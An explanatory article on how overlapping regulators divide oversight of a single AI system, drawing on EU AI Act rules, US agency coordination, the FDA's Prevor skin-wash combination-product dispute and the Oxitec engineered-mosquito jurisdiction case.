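# How overlapping regulators divide oversight of a single AI system

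## Why one AI system answers to several regulators

Regulatory overlap arises when two or more public bodies hold legal power over the same product, company or decision. It is much older than artificial intelligence, and several authorities have long regulated food, medicines, banks and power lines. An AI system can easily come under several regulators because most of the law that applies to it concerns something other than AI, such as the safety of medical products, the handling of personal data or the honesty of advertising. Some jurisdictions, most prominently the European Union, have also passed laws specifically about AI, which have their own supervisors.

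Hospitals might use a model to sort emergency patients. The model scores each patient using their vital signs, complaint and medical history, and nurses attend to the patients with the highest scores first.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the safety and effectiveness of medical devices, so its power over the triage model depends on whether the model counts as one. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and the FDA explained its current reading of that exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The FDA's earlier guidance automatically treated software for time-critical decisions, which can include triage, as a device. The agency has now cut most of that language but, according to the National Law Review, left at least one passage that keeps such software under its authority,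 perhaps by mistake. A developer therefore cannot be sure from the text whether the FDA expects to review a triage model.

The hospital answers to a different regulator, the Office for Civil Rights in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces a ban on discrimination by race, colour, national origin, age, sex or disability in federally funded health programmes. HHS applies the ban to decision tools that hospitals use for risk prediction, diagnosis and the allocation of resources, so the office would ask whether the triage scores put some groups of patients at a disadvantage. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery points out in *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools* that the hospital has this duty regardless of the developer's duties. HHS declined requests to make algorithm developers share the liability. The rule now covers slightly less than it did. LeadingAge,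 an association of care providers for older people, reported in *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* (2026) that a federal court struck out the rule's wider definition of sex discrimination in October 2025 and that HHS will not enforce the vacated provisions.

Other American investigators can act without relying on health law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive business conduct and would compare the developer's accuracy claims with its internal tests. State attorneys general can do the same under their own consumer laws, and can also ask about privacy and civil rights. *No Single AI Rulebook but Plenty of Investigators* (National Law Review, 2026) also lists the Department of Justice, which can investigate a company's statements to government customers, and congressional committees, which can demand its testing records.

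A European hospital that bought the same model would answer to a different set of regulators. The national data-protection authority would ask whether the hospital may lawfully process the records under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. If the software counts as a medical device, a notified body, an outside assessor designated by an EU country, may have to check its safety and performance before sale. The European Commission accepts in draft guidelines that triage systems can be medical devices, as the regulatory-affairs society RAPS reported in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. The EU AI Act also names emergency triage as a high-risk use, as the law firm Osborne Clarke notes. The market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices AI systems once they are on the market, would therefore ask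 about data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain the system's documentation from that authority, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that they also keep any power they have to ask the company directly.

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI by risk. It bans a short list of practices, requires some systems to disclose that they are AI, places duties on the makers of general-purpose models, and reserves its full set of safety and documentation duties for *high-risk AI systems*. A system is high-risk if its use is on a list in the Act, which includes hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, or if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, for which EU product law already requires outside assessment. National authorities enforce most of these rules, while the AI Office, a department of the European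 Commission, supervises general-purpose models and most systems that a company builds on its own models. The EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The amendment postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

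The regulators that oversee an AI system can change with its use, though the software may hardly differ. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) mapped nine categories of AI agent, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks through other software, to the EU laws that each one triggers. Most share one design, a language model that calls external tools. An agent that screens job applications is subject to the AI Act's high-risk duties and the GDPR's limits on automated decisions. A customer-service agent faces lighter transparency rules and the GDPR, but it can become high-risk if a company lets it inform credit or insurance decisions. In their analysis, the laws that apply depend on the field of use, the actions the agent takes and the people whose rights it affects.

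### Why legislatures create overlaps and mergers seldom remove them

The laws that apply to the triage list were written at very different times. Congress created the FTC in 1914, gave the FDA its main powers over devices in 1976 and included the health-care discrimination ban in the Affordable Care Act of 2010. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, its medical device law in 2017 and the AI Act in 2024. The drafters of each law were addressing a harm they saw at the time, and most of them did not know about triage software.

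*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) is the standard account of how such layers build up in the United States. It uses "shared regulatory space" for any field in which several agencies hold power, and treats much of the overlap as accidental. Successive Congresses add duties to existing agencies, and the result may be something "no one would vote for again", even if members voted for every part. Courts also add overlap, as in 2007, when the Supreme Court read the Clean Air Act to cover greenhouse gases. That gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a power over vehicle emissions that overlaps with another agency's power over fuel economy.

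Some overlaps are deliberate, however. Congressional committees each want a share of a new programme for the agency they oversee, and when several agencies share a task, members can claim credit for its successes and blame someone else's agency for its failures. Overlap can also result from a compromise. Suppose the House, the Senate and the President disagree about how far to tighten vehicle emission standards at the expense of established car makers. An environmental agency acting alone would go further than all three could accept, and a transport agency would not go far enough. If the two agencies share the power, they have to settle somewhere in between, which all three sides may prefer to having no new rule. Freeman and Rossi think the origin of an overlap matters later, because Congress will tend to resist efforts to undo an overlap that serves its members but may welcome help with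 one that nobody intended.

Freeman and Rossi give three reasons why merging agencies seldom fixes overlapping oversight. First, committees, officials and interest groups defend the existing division, so Congress rarely agrees to a merger. Fifteen federal agencies have a part in food safety, for example, and Congress left the division of power among them largely alone when it overhauled food law in 2011. Second, the President cannot carry out a large reorganisation without Congress. Third, a merger tends to move the overlap inside the new agency. More than forty agencies shared homeland-security work before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress then brought many of them into a single department, but disputes over who investigates drug trafficking continued. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the arrangements could lead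 to duplicate investigations and endanger officers.

GAO's tally loosely fits the first of these reasons. Since 2011, GAO has made 2,003 recommendations to agencies and 145 suggestions to Congress for reducing duplication or saving money. By March 2026, agencies had fully carried out 74% of the recommendations and Congress 43% of the suggestions, according to GAO's *2026 Annual Report* (2026). Many of these items concern only cost savings, so the figures reflect how slowly Congress acts in general rather than its willingness to approve mergers.

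A single AI regulator would face the same problem. It would either have to take over medical, privacy, banking and consumer law wherever software is involved, or become one more regulator alongside the existing ones. The EU took the second course when it added the AI Act on top of its existing product laws. Two years later, its legislators were amending the Act, partly to reduce duplication with those laws.

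### Devices for sharing the work

Since overlaps persist, legislatures and agencies try to manage them. Three legal devices do most of the work.

A *lead agency* is the regulator with main responsibility for a product or decision that several regulators have power over. The others may advise, keep a veto on certain points, or leave the matter to the lead. The strength of the arrangement depends on what the lead can decide without them.

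A *rule based on main function* assigns each product to a single regulator according to what the product mainly does. The United States treats combined medical products this way, under a test called primary mode of action. The rule is hard to apply when a product has two functions of similar weight. Software adds another difficulty because an update can change its main function after sale.

A *consultation duty* is a legal obligation on one regulator to seek, and sometimes to follow, another's view before it decides. Freeman and Rossi arrange American examples by the burden they place on the deciding agency, from lightest to heaviest:

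| What the deciding agency must do | Example |
|---|---|
| Nothing; it may consult if it wishes | EPA, when it registers a pesticide |
| Consult, then weigh the answer itself | Any federal agency whose project may threaten a protected species |
| Publish the other agencies' comments with its own reply | EPA, when it writes general pesticide rules |
| Follow the advice unless it conflicts with the law | The federal energy regulator, when it licenses a dam |
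| Obtain the other agency's agreement | The Interior Department, which needs EPA's consent to rules on coal-mining waste |

The species duty is formally procedural, but an agency that ignores the wildlife experts risks penalties and defeat in court, so their opinion works almost as a veto.

Agencies also use simpler arrangements, often without a new law. A *hand-off* sets the point where responsibility passes from one regulator to another. President Obama joked about one in 2011, saying that the Interior Department looked after salmon in fresh water and the Commerce Department took over in salt water. With *shared files*, regulators exchange data or work from a single set of documents. In a *joint review*, they examine a product together on one timetable, so the applicant doesn't have to go from office to office.

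Permitting for American power lines is an early example of these devices combined. A line across federal land can need approval from many agencies. In 2005 Congress told the Department of Energy to coordinate the permits, and the next year nine agencies signed an agreement that made it the lead. But applicants went on applying to one agency after another. A second agreement in 2009 gave the lead to the departments that manage the land, and to the federal energy regulator for all other projects. It also set deadlines and required a single record. Freeman and Rossi consider the new terms an improvement but warn that courts generally cannot enforce agreements between agencies, and that a disgruntled agency can block one by refusing to cooperate.

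None of these devices necessarily takes power away from anyone. Camacho and Glicksman (2021), in *Designing Regulation Across Organizations*, argue that reformers often confuse three separate matters: how centralised power is, how far it overlaps, and how far those who hold it coordinate. Two regulators can have completely overlapping powers and still coordinate well. Camacho and Glicksman add that power can be split by task, for example with one body setting standards, another inspecting and a third imposing penalties.

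### Gaps and duplicated review

Oversight divided among several regulators can fail in two ways. A *gap* is a risk that no regulator examines, either because none has the power to or because each leaves it to another. *Duplicated review* occurs when two regulators examine the same question about the same product.

The second definition depends on the words "same question." GAO uses two broader terms. According to Thompson Grants's *GAO Promotes More Federal Efforts To Reduce Fragmentation, Overlap*, fragmentation means that several agencies work in one broad area of national need, and overlap means that they have similar goals or serve similar people. Both terms can apply even if no agency repeats another's work. The FDA and the civil rights office would not duplicate each other if the FDA examined whether the triage model's scores identify the sickest patients and the civil rights office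 examined whether they disadvantage a group. They would if both demanded the same accuracy tests broken down by race and age.

The triage model could also go into use without any federal regulator having first checked that it works, even though several oversee it. If the FDA decides that the software is not a device, the civil rights office still looks for discrimination and the FTC for false claims. But a model that ranks patients equally badly for every group could satisfy both regulators if its maker advertises it honestly.

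Some overlap is worthwhile because a second regulator can catch what the first misses. Freeman and Rossi imagine an offshore drilling rig whose main regulator has grown lax, and a Coast Guard inspection that finds the fault anyway. If a careful reviewer misses 20% of defects, two careful reviewers working independently together miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). But if each relaxes because the other is there and misses 50%, together they miss 25% (0.5 × 0.5), which is worse than one careful reviewer and costs more. The pair does better than one careful reviewer only if each member misses fewer than about 45% of defects (the square root of 0.2).

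The 4% figure depends on the reviewers' independence as well as their effort. If each reviewer misses a share *p* of defects and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that both miss is *p*² + *r* *p*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 20% and *r* at one half, both miss 12% of defects. With *r* at 1, the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed. Two regulators who read the same test report from the same manufacturer are likely to miss the same defects, so sharing files avoids duplicated work but also loses some of the protection of a second review.

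*Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003), by the American environmental law scholar William Buzbee, gives a reason to expect reviewers to relax when they share oversight. It compares shared regulatory power to a common pasture, which herders overgraze because each keeps the gain from an extra animal while all of them share the damage. When many bodies could regulate a problem, each has an incentive to do too little. The first to act pays for the investigation and angers the industry, while the benefit spreads widely and others may take the credit. A regulator that waits risks little blame, because the public cannot easily tell whose job it was. In the extreme case, every regulator waits for another, none of them catches anything, and adding more does not help.

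Shared power can also push an agency to act, because a rival is active in the same area. Freeman and Rossi count this competition among the advantages of shared power, but they doubt that anyone can generalise. Legal scholar Jason Marisam, whom they cite, argues that agencies with duplicate powers most often abdicate. Camacho and Glicksman find that useful evidence on the trade-offs is still lacking, so the record of particular cases is the best guide available.

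One recent case partly fits Buzbee's argument. GAO found in 2025 that thirteen federal agencies, including the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, were running overlapping efforts against consumer scams. The agencies were active, but the government had no national strategy, and the agencies did not work together to collect data on how common scams are. GAO told the FBI to lead the development of a strategy and to work with the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau on a single estimate of the number of victims.

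## Drug and device combinations, assigned by primary mode of action

The FDA has separate centres for reviewing drugs, devices, and biological products such as vaccines and blood, each with its own approval rules. Many products fall into two of these classes. A syringe sold filled with medicine is both a device and a drug, and so is an implant with a drug coating. Without a way to choose between the centres, the maker might need approval from both.

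In the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, Congress required the FDA to assign each *combination product*, meaning one that joins a drug, a device or a biological product with another of the three, to a single centre according to its *primary mode of action*. Congress did not define that phrase. The FDA set up a procedure for assigning products in 1991, and in 2002 Congress required it to create an Office of Combination Products to run the procedure, but companies had no written definition of the phrase until 2005.

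### How the FDA chooses the lead centre

The definition is now part of the FDA's *Product Jurisdiction* regulation, and the agency applies it in two steps. It first classifies each part of the product. A part has a biological mode of action if it works by means of a vaccine, serum, blood component or something similar. If not, it has a device mode of action if it meets the statutory definition of a device, which excludes anything that achieves its "primary intended purposes through chemical action within or on the body" or that the body must metabolise for it to work. Any other medical part has a drug mode of action. Each part gets only one label, even if it works in several ways.

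The FDA then compares the parts to find the product's primary mode of action, which is the one "expected to make the greatest contribution to the overall intended therapeutic effects". "Therapeutic" here also covers diagnosis, prevention and any intended effect on the body's structure or functions. If the drug part contributes most, the drug centre leads, and the same rule applies to the device and biological parts.

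The word "expected" matters because companies usually ask for an assignment early in development, before they have much evidence. When the FDA published the definition in the Federal Register (2005), it admitted that neither the agency nor the company may know the main action at that stage. Some products also have two different actions, neither subordinate to the other. In these cases, under the regulation, the FDA assigns the product to the centre that already regulates combination products raising similar questions of safety and effectiveness. If no such products exist, it picks the centre with the most expertise on the most significant safety and effectiveness questions. Companies and others had asked for both tests at public meetings. The FDA put precedent first, which keeps similar products together but can repeat an early mistake in assignment.

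A company that is unsure where its product belongs files a *request for designation*. The request can run to 15 pages and must describe the product, list every known mode of action and recommend a centre. The office has five working days to check that the request is complete, and then 60 days to decide. If it misses the deadline, the centre the company recommended becomes the lead. The decision binds the agency, which can change it only with the company's consent or for public health or other compelling reasons.

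The lead centre may consult the other centres, and in some cases the FDA may still require separate applications. The regulation does not require consultation on each product or give a consulted centre a veto, so on paper it belongs near the light end of Freeman and Rossi's scale. In practice, the FDA expects consultation on most combination products. For instance, a drug centre team reviewing a prefilled injector will often ask engineers in the device centre whether the mechanism works.

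### Prevor's skin wash

Prevor, a French company, makes Diphoterine Skin Wash, a spray for industrial workers splashed with acids or alkalis. The can uses compressed gas to spray a solution of about 96% water and 4% diphoterine, a compound that binds to and neutralises acids and bases. Prevor has sold the spray as a device outside the United States since 1996. In August 2009 it asked the FDA to confirm that the spray was also a device in the United States. Prevor said that rinsing the chemical off the skin accounted for about 90% of the effect and neutralising it for about 10%.

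The office replied in October that the can was a device and the liquid a drug, because the liquid achieved its purposes "at least in part" through chemical action. The office also said the liquid contributed more than the can, so the drug centre would lead. Prevor appealed within the FDA in March 2010, and thirteen months later a more senior office upheld the decision in much the same words.

A great deal of money depended on the assignment. Many devices reach the American market through a 510(k) notification, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new drug application normally needs clinical trials, and its fee is also much higher. The law firm Faegre Baker Daniels put the fiscal 2015 fees at $5,018 for a 510(k) and $2.34 million for a new drug application, as Fierce Biotech reported in *Court ruling against FDA*.

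Prevor sued in 2011, and in *Prevor v. Food and Drug Administration* (2012) the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that the FDA had acted arbitrarily. Nobody disputed that the liquid had some chemical effect, but Congress had excluded only products that achieve their *primary* purposes chemically. By adding "in part", the FDA had stretched the exclusion to cover almost any chemical effect. It had also offered no scientific analysis of its own. Judge Rosemary Collyer was also troubled that the FDA had sent a rival product, a lotion on a sponge for removing toxic chemicals from skin, to the device centre. The FDA explained that the sponge scrubs the chemical off, whereas the can only delivers a liquid that does so. She called this "a most ephemeral distinction" and sent the case back to the agency.

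In May 2013 the FDA reached the same result by different reasoning. It now held that the spray had a single purpose, to help prevent and minimise chemical burns, and that washing and neutralising were only means to that purpose. It also replaced "in part" with a new test, under which a product is not a device if chemical action "meaningfully contributes" to its purpose. The agency conceded that it might have made a mistake in the earlier lotion case, which it had decided before the fallback steps existed. It said that today it would probably find the lotion's main action impossible to identify and might well send it to the drug centre.

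Prevor sued again, and Judge Collyer decided the case in *Prevor v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2014). She accepted the single purpose, since Prevor had used almost the same words in its own request, and she accepted the FDA's account of how the spray differed from the lotion. But she rejected the new test because a product can contribute meaningfully to a result without achieving it, and Congress had chosen the word "achieve". Congress had also narrowed the exclusion in 1990 so that fewer products would count as drugs. She refused Prevor's request to declare the spray a device, because that would have required overruling the agency's scientific findings. She noted that the FDA could still call the liquid a drug if it read the law plausibly.

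In *Diphoterine Skin Wash, Request for Designation* (January 2015), the FDA dropped its "meaningfully contributes" standard and argued that the liquid would achieve its purpose by neutralising the chemical on the skin. Its evidence was fairly strong. An emergency shower has to deliver 20 gallons of water a minute for 15 minutes, about 1,100 litres in all, while Prevor's largest can holds five litres, so rinsing alone seemed unlikely to explain any success. In a study of twenty rats with acid burns, wounds rinsed with diphoterine healed better than those rinsed with the same volume of saline or calcium gluconate. On its website, Prevor also attributed the product's effect to its chemistry.

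The 90% figure rested on two laboratory studies, from which Prevor and the FDA drew opposite conclusions. In the first, Prevor filled a small beaker with a strong alkali and added liquid, letting the mixture overflow, until the pH fell from 14 to 9. This took 68 ml of its solution or 149 ml of water. In the second, the alkali could not overflow. Reaching the same pH took 2,250 ml of the solution, and Prevor calculated that it would have taken about 1,000 litres of water. Prevor concluded that physical removal accounted for most of the effect, because preventing overflow increased the amount of solution needed 33-fold. The FDA concluded that the chemistry mattered a great deal, because less than half as much solution as water was needed in the first study, and less than a four-hundredth as much in the second.

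Both sides did the arithmetic correctly, and neither comparison gives a 90/10 split. When two effects work together, each one's share depends on what the analyst holds fixed. The studies could not have settled the question anyway, because liquid added to a beaker behaves differently from liquid sprayed on skin.

The FDA also thought the percentages were irrelevant. On its reading, a liquid that achieves its purpose chemically is a drug whether or not it also works physically. Once the agency had classified the liquid as a drug, it attributed everything the liquid did, including the rinsing, to the drug part. The last step compared the liquid with the can, so the classification had already decided the case. Under the regulation, the FDA weighs one part of a product against another, although most people would expect a "primary mode of action" test to weigh rinsing against neutralising.

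The dispute over which centre should review the spray had by then lasted five years and five months. In that time the FDA had not assessed whether the spray was safe or worked, and it wrote in 2015 that it would not do so until Prevor applied for permission to sell it. The main-function rule had given the spray a single lead centre, as Congress wanted. Both centres had the expertise to judge parts of the product, but neither had an application to review.

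### The 2016 amendment

A week after the second ruling, lawyers at Faegre Drinker asked in *Drug-Device Apple Cart Upset Again* (2014) whether it was time for Congress to act. Congress did so in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. The act put the definition of primary mode of action into the statute and barred the FDA from finding that a combination product's main action is that of a drug or biological product "solely because" it has any chemical action in or on the body. A company that disagrees with an assignment can now demand a reasoned explanation that addresses the scientific evidence. It can also propose studies of how much the chemical action matters, and the FDA has up to 90 days to try to agree with the company on their design.

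The amendment would have ruled out the FDA's crudest argument against Prevor, but probably not its last one. By 2015 the agency was relying on evidence about how the spray would prevent burns, not merely on the fact that it had a chemical effect. The new limit also applies when the FDA compares a product's parts, whereas Prevor lost at the earlier stage, when the agency decides whether each part is a drug or a device. Congress did not change the words "achieve its primary intended purposes" in the device definition.

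That definition became more important in 2021, when a federal appeals court held in *Genus Medical Technologies v. FDA* that the agency may not regulate as a drug a product that meets the definition of a device. Congress then wrote exceptions for a few kinds of product. The FDA once classed medical maggots, which clean wounds, as a device, and Prevor cited them as a precedent. In fiscal 2024 the Office of Combination Products was still considering how to classify maggots and leeches.

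### The office's record since 2020

Few disputes go as far as Prevor's. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2024, which ran from October 2023 to September 2024, gives the volume of work over five years:

| Fiscal year | Formal designation decisions | Informal assessments | New combination product applications | Consultations between centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9 | 79 | 557 | 1,146 |
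| 2021 | 3 | 46 | 596 | 1,202 |
| 2022 | 4 | 49 | 674 | 1,149 |
| 2023 | 8 | 60 | 735 | 1,199 |
| 2024 | 11 | 39 | 645 | 1,162 |

Applications rose by about 8% in 2024, although the reported total fell because the FDA stopped counting emergency and compassionate use for single patients that year. The FDA also removed these cases from the 2023 figure and made other corrections, which reduced it from 735 to 598. The drug centre led on 67% of the applications, the biologics centre on 21% and the device centre on 11%.

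The office made all eleven of its formal decisions in 2024 within 60 days, with a median of exactly 60. This slightly overstates the FDA's speed, because the 60 days start only when the office accepts a request as complete. It received 48 requests that year and turned back 34 of them (71%) for lack of information. Another five companies withdrew their requests. Some of the 34 may be repeat attempts, since companies often submit several times before the office accepts a request.

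Most companies prefer an informal route, the pre-request, which has no page limit and allows more discussion, but the FDA's answer is not binding. The office finished 39 of these in 2024, three quarters of them within its 60-day target, though that clock can start after the first submission. Eastern Research Group's *Assessment of Combination Product Review Practices in PDUFA VI* (2020), a study of 46 pre-requests done for the FDA, found that the median time from first submission to answer was 66 days and the longest was 348. The FDA had to ask for more information in 57% of the cases. Some companies had been reluctant to hand over data that might count against the classification they wanted.

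A company has 15 days to ask the office to reconsider, using no new information, and the office must answer within another 15. Appeals to more senior officials have no such deadline. Prevor's took 13 months, and another company had been waiting 18 months when its representatives petitioned the FDA to set time limits, according to Medtech Insight's *Combination Product Designations At US FDA Need Faster Appeals, Petition Says*. Only one of the eleven decisions in 2024 led to a request for reconsideration or an appeal.

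Consultation is harder to judge because the FDA's annual report does not include the share of answers that arrived on time. The drug centre asked for 707 of the 1,162 consultations in 2024, and 704 of those requests went to the device centre. Eastern Research Group studied a sample of 86 requests from the drug centre to the device centre, on applications active between September 2018 and January 2020, and found that the device centre answered 34% by the date requested. The drug centre was also at fault, as it had sent only 56% of its requests within the recommended two weeks or so, sometimes to the wrong team. Device reviewers often could not get into the drug centre's databases. Some companies complained that device questions reached them near the end of a review stage or after it.

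The consultants still called the process "fundamentally sound", and staff in the drug centre were broadly content with the advice once a request reached a reviewer. An internal FDA study that began in 2014 had already found consultations too cumbersome, as Citeline reported in *FDA's Combo Product Consultations To Be Streamlined*. Late advice does not seem to make the lead centre miss its deadlines. By preliminary figures for 2024, the FDA acted on 96% of standard new drug applications for combination products within its ten-month goal, and on all the generic ones. Reviewers may be making up for the delay by working faster or by accepting answers informally by email, which Eastern Research Group observed.

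The office's director, James Bertram, told a conference in November 2025 that a number of people had left over the past year but that work was "relatively stable" (Al-Faruque, 2025, *OCP director*). His figures were for fiscal 2024, before most of those departures, so they cannot be used to check his claim.

### Software that doses or accompanies a drug

Software has no chemical action, so if it is a medical product, it is a device. When software calculates how much of a drug a patient should take, the drug should nearly always provide the primary mode of action under the reasoning the FDA applied to Prevor's can. An algorithm that calculates insulin doses, for example, cannot lower blood sugar without insulin.

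The main-action test applies only to combination products, so in practice the device centre handles much of this software. In February 2025 the FDA cleared Control-IQ+ for adults with type 2 diabetes. This algorithm from Tandem Diabetes Care adjusts an insulin pump using readings from a glucose sensor. Patients get the insulin separately and can choose from more than one brand. Under the regulation, products sold separately form a combination only if the label of one ties it to a specific, named other. In *CDRH Perspective*, an October 2025 talk, Lessard (2025), who heads the device centre's drug-delivery division, makes the same distinction between a stand-alone delivery device and the device part of a combination, such as an autoinjector.

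If a company built the same algorithm into a pen prefilled with one brand of insulin, the pen would be a combination product. The FDA has generally sent prefilled delivery devices to its drug centre, so the lead reviewer would change even though the code and its possible errors would be the same.

Programs that accompany a drug without dosing it are split in a similar way between drug and device review. In 2017 the FDA approved Abilify MyCite through a drug application. This antipsychotic tablet contains a sensor that lets a phone app record when the patient has swallowed it. In April 2025 the FDA authorised CT-132 as a device in its own right. People with episodic migraine use this smartphone treatment from Click Therapeutics alongside their usual medicines. In draft guidance of 2023 the FDA also proposed to treat what an app displays as part of a drug's labelling if the drug's maker distributes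 the app for use with the drug. So how an app is reviewed can depend on who supplies it. The FDA's 2024 report lists the regulatory status of software used with drugs among the questions the Office of Combination Products was still trying to clarify.

The regulation has no special provision for software updates. The office decides once, usually before the company has finished the product, and the rule doesn't require a new comparison later. If an app that at first recorded doses later began to recommend them, the original assignment would stand unless the company agreed to a change or the FDA found a compelling reason to impose one.

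### Whether a general-purpose AI has a main action

The FDA could not currently apply the primary mode of action rule to a general-purpose model. Legally, a mode of action is a means of achieving an intended therapeutic effect, and a model offered for writing, coding and search has no such effect. If its developer promotes it for diagnosing illness, the FDA may be able to regulate it as a device for that use, but this would cover only one of the model's thousands of uses.

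A legislature could write a broader rule that assigned each AI system to the regulator of its main function, but it would have to say how to measure "main". The FDA can compare a drug with a device because both contribute to the same result, such as fewer burns. Drafting a contract and interpreting a rash have no common result. If the rule counted use, a model with 3% of its conversations about medicine and 40% about office work would not be assigned to the medical regulator, even though the medical conversations might carry most of the risk.

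The second fallback step suits AI better because it is based on the most serious safety question rather than the largest function. It would send that model to the regulator that knows most about medical errors. Somebody would still have to decide that a wrong diagnosis is worse than a leaked bank record, and revisit that decision as the model and its uses changed.

The FDA's three centres answer to one commissioner, and a single office decides the boundaries between them. The agency describes the regulation as a matter of "agency management and organization". A bad assignment can delay a company's product by years, as arguably happened to Prevor, but the FDA as a whole keeps all its powers over the product, and the lead centre can still call on the expertise of the other two. By contrast, the separate American agencies that divide oversight of engineered mosquitoes and cell-cultured meat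 have no common superior below the President.

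## Engineered mosquitoes and cell-cultured meat, divided between separate US agencies

The United States has no general law on genetic engineering. In 1984 the Reagan administration set up a working group to decide whether the country needed one. The group concluded that existing laws on food, drugs, pesticides and plant pests were mostly sufficient, because they could protect the public sooner than new legislation and because engineered products had too many different uses to fit under a single statute. This led to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986), a White House policy under which each agency applies the laws it already has.

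The framework assigns products by their use and, where possible, gives each use to a single agency. Where several agencies have power over a product, it names a lead and expects them to consolidate or coordinate their reviews. Its chart of commercial products includes these entries, in which the Department of Agriculture (USDA) appears through two of its services:

| Product | Lead agency | Also involved |
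|---|---|---|
| Food and food additives | FDA | USDA's food inspectors, for meat and poultry |
| Drugs for animals | FDA | None |
| Plants and animals | USDA's animal and plant health service | USDA's food inspectors and the FDA, for food uses |
| Microbes released as pesticides | EPA | USDA's animal and plant health service, if the microbe is a plant pest, an animal pathogen or otherwise needs its permit |

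The White House predicted that naming lead agencies would reduce concern about overlapping reviews (Reagan Library, 1986). Fogelman (1987) criticized the framework for its remaining overlaps, gaps and grey areas, and warned that companies might shop around for the most convenient agency. Later administrations updated the framework in 1992 and 2017 but kept its method. Because the framework is only a policy, it cannot give an agency a power that Congress has withheld.

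A mosquito engineered to reduce mosquito numbers does not fit the chart well. It is an animal, but the USDA's powers over such organisms mainly concern threats to crops and livestock. The chart's pesticide entry covers only microbes, although the mosquito is used like a pesticide.

### Oxitec's search for a regulator

Oxitec, a British company, breeds *Aedes aegypti*, a mosquito that can carry dengue, Zika and chikungunya. It releases males, which do not bite, to mate with wild females. Males of its early strain, OX513A, carry a gene that kills more than 95% of their offspring unless the larvae receive tetracycline, an antibiotic that Oxitec supplies during breeding. Repeated releases therefore shrink the local population. The Florida Keys Mosquito Control District wanted to try the method.

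The USDA had traditionally regulated engineered insects (Aldrich 2016, *The Rise of the Mutants*), so Oxitec went there first. According to WSIU's *Biotech Firms Caught in Regulatory No Man's Land*, the company waited 18 months to hear that it had the wrong agency and should try the FDA. *GE mosquito release remains on indefinite hold* (2012), by the campaign group Friends of the Earth, dates the USDA's refusal to November 2011 and compares the agencies' handling of the case to a game of "hot potato". By May 2012 Oxitec had opened an investigational new animal drug file with the FDA, which is the route to field-testing an unapproved veterinary drug.

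The FDA could treat a mosquito this way because the legal definition of a drug covers both remedies for disease and non-food products meant to change how a person's or animal's body is built or works. A gene that kills a mosquito's offspring affects how the mosquito's body works, so on this reading the gene was the drug and the mosquito was the animal that received it.

The FDA published a draft environmental assessment in March 2016 and cleared a single trial at Key Haven, a neighbourhood in the Keys, on 5 August. Science News reported in *FDA OKs first GM mosquito trial in U.S. but hurdles remain* that local officials still had the final say. In a local referendum later that year, majorities in 31 of 33 precincts supported the technology, according to *Unanimous Decisions by US EPA, State of Florida Approve Environmentally Sustainable Oxitec* on the Keys Mosquito Project's site, which promotes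 the trial.

The trial did not go ahead, because the federal government was reconsidering who should regulate engineered mosquitoes. In July 2015 the White House had told the EPA, the FDA and the USDA to clarify their roles in biotechnology. The FDA issued draft guidance on mosquitoes on 19 January 2017, the last full day of the Obama administration, and the final version on 5 October.

The guidance had to deal with a problem that Congress created in 1975. Until then, a substance that controlled mosquitoes could be both an animal drug and a pesticide, and so come under both the FDA and the EPA. Congress removed this overlap by excluding new animal drugs from the definition of a pesticide. Read literally, the change could have given the FDA authority over every mosquito spray in the country, since any insecticide affects the functions of an insect's body. In practice, the EPA kept registering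 products that kill mosquitoes or stop them breeding, and the FDA agreed that it should.

FDA (2017) put that practice in writing and extended it to engineered insects. A product intended to reduce a mosquito population is a pesticide regulated by the EPA, whatever technology it uses. A product is a drug regulated by the FDA if it is intended to prevent disease in people or animals, reduce the amount of virus inside a mosquito, or make the mosquito less likely to pass the virus on. A company that wants to make both kinds of claim may contact either agency, and the two will consult each other. The guidance has no rule for choosing between the agencies in these cases, whereas combined medical products are assigned by their primary mode of action. It also does not bind the FDA or anyone else.

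Some members of the public found it odd that intended use could turn a drug into a pesticide. The FDA replied in its *Clarification of the Food and Drug Administration and Environmental Protection Agency Jurisdiction* (2017) that its own law already classifies substances by intended use. For example, a substance is a drug when given to an animal to treat a disease, but may be a food additive when a farmer uses it to stop mould growing in feed.

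Oxitec and one of its leading opponents in the Keys, Ed Russo of the Florida Keys Environmental Coalition, both welcomed the transfer. Russo told the Florida public broadcaster WLRN (2017) that the EPA had "more stringent regulations" and would concentrate on the environment. Oxitec announced in *FDA issues final Guidance for Industry, transferring regulatory authority to EPA* (2017) that it would apply to the EPA with the strain the FDA had reviewed, and in May 2018 the EPA was taking public comments on an application.

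Oxitec then switched to a new strain, OX5034, whose female offspring die while the males survive and pass the gene on. The EPA announced the new request in September 2019 and granted an experimental permit on 30 April 2020. Oxitec reports that Florida's agriculture department gave its approval in June 2020. The first releases began in the week of 26 April 2021, according to the mosquito district and Oxitec's joint *FKMCD Oxitec Mosquito Project Fact Sheet* (2021).

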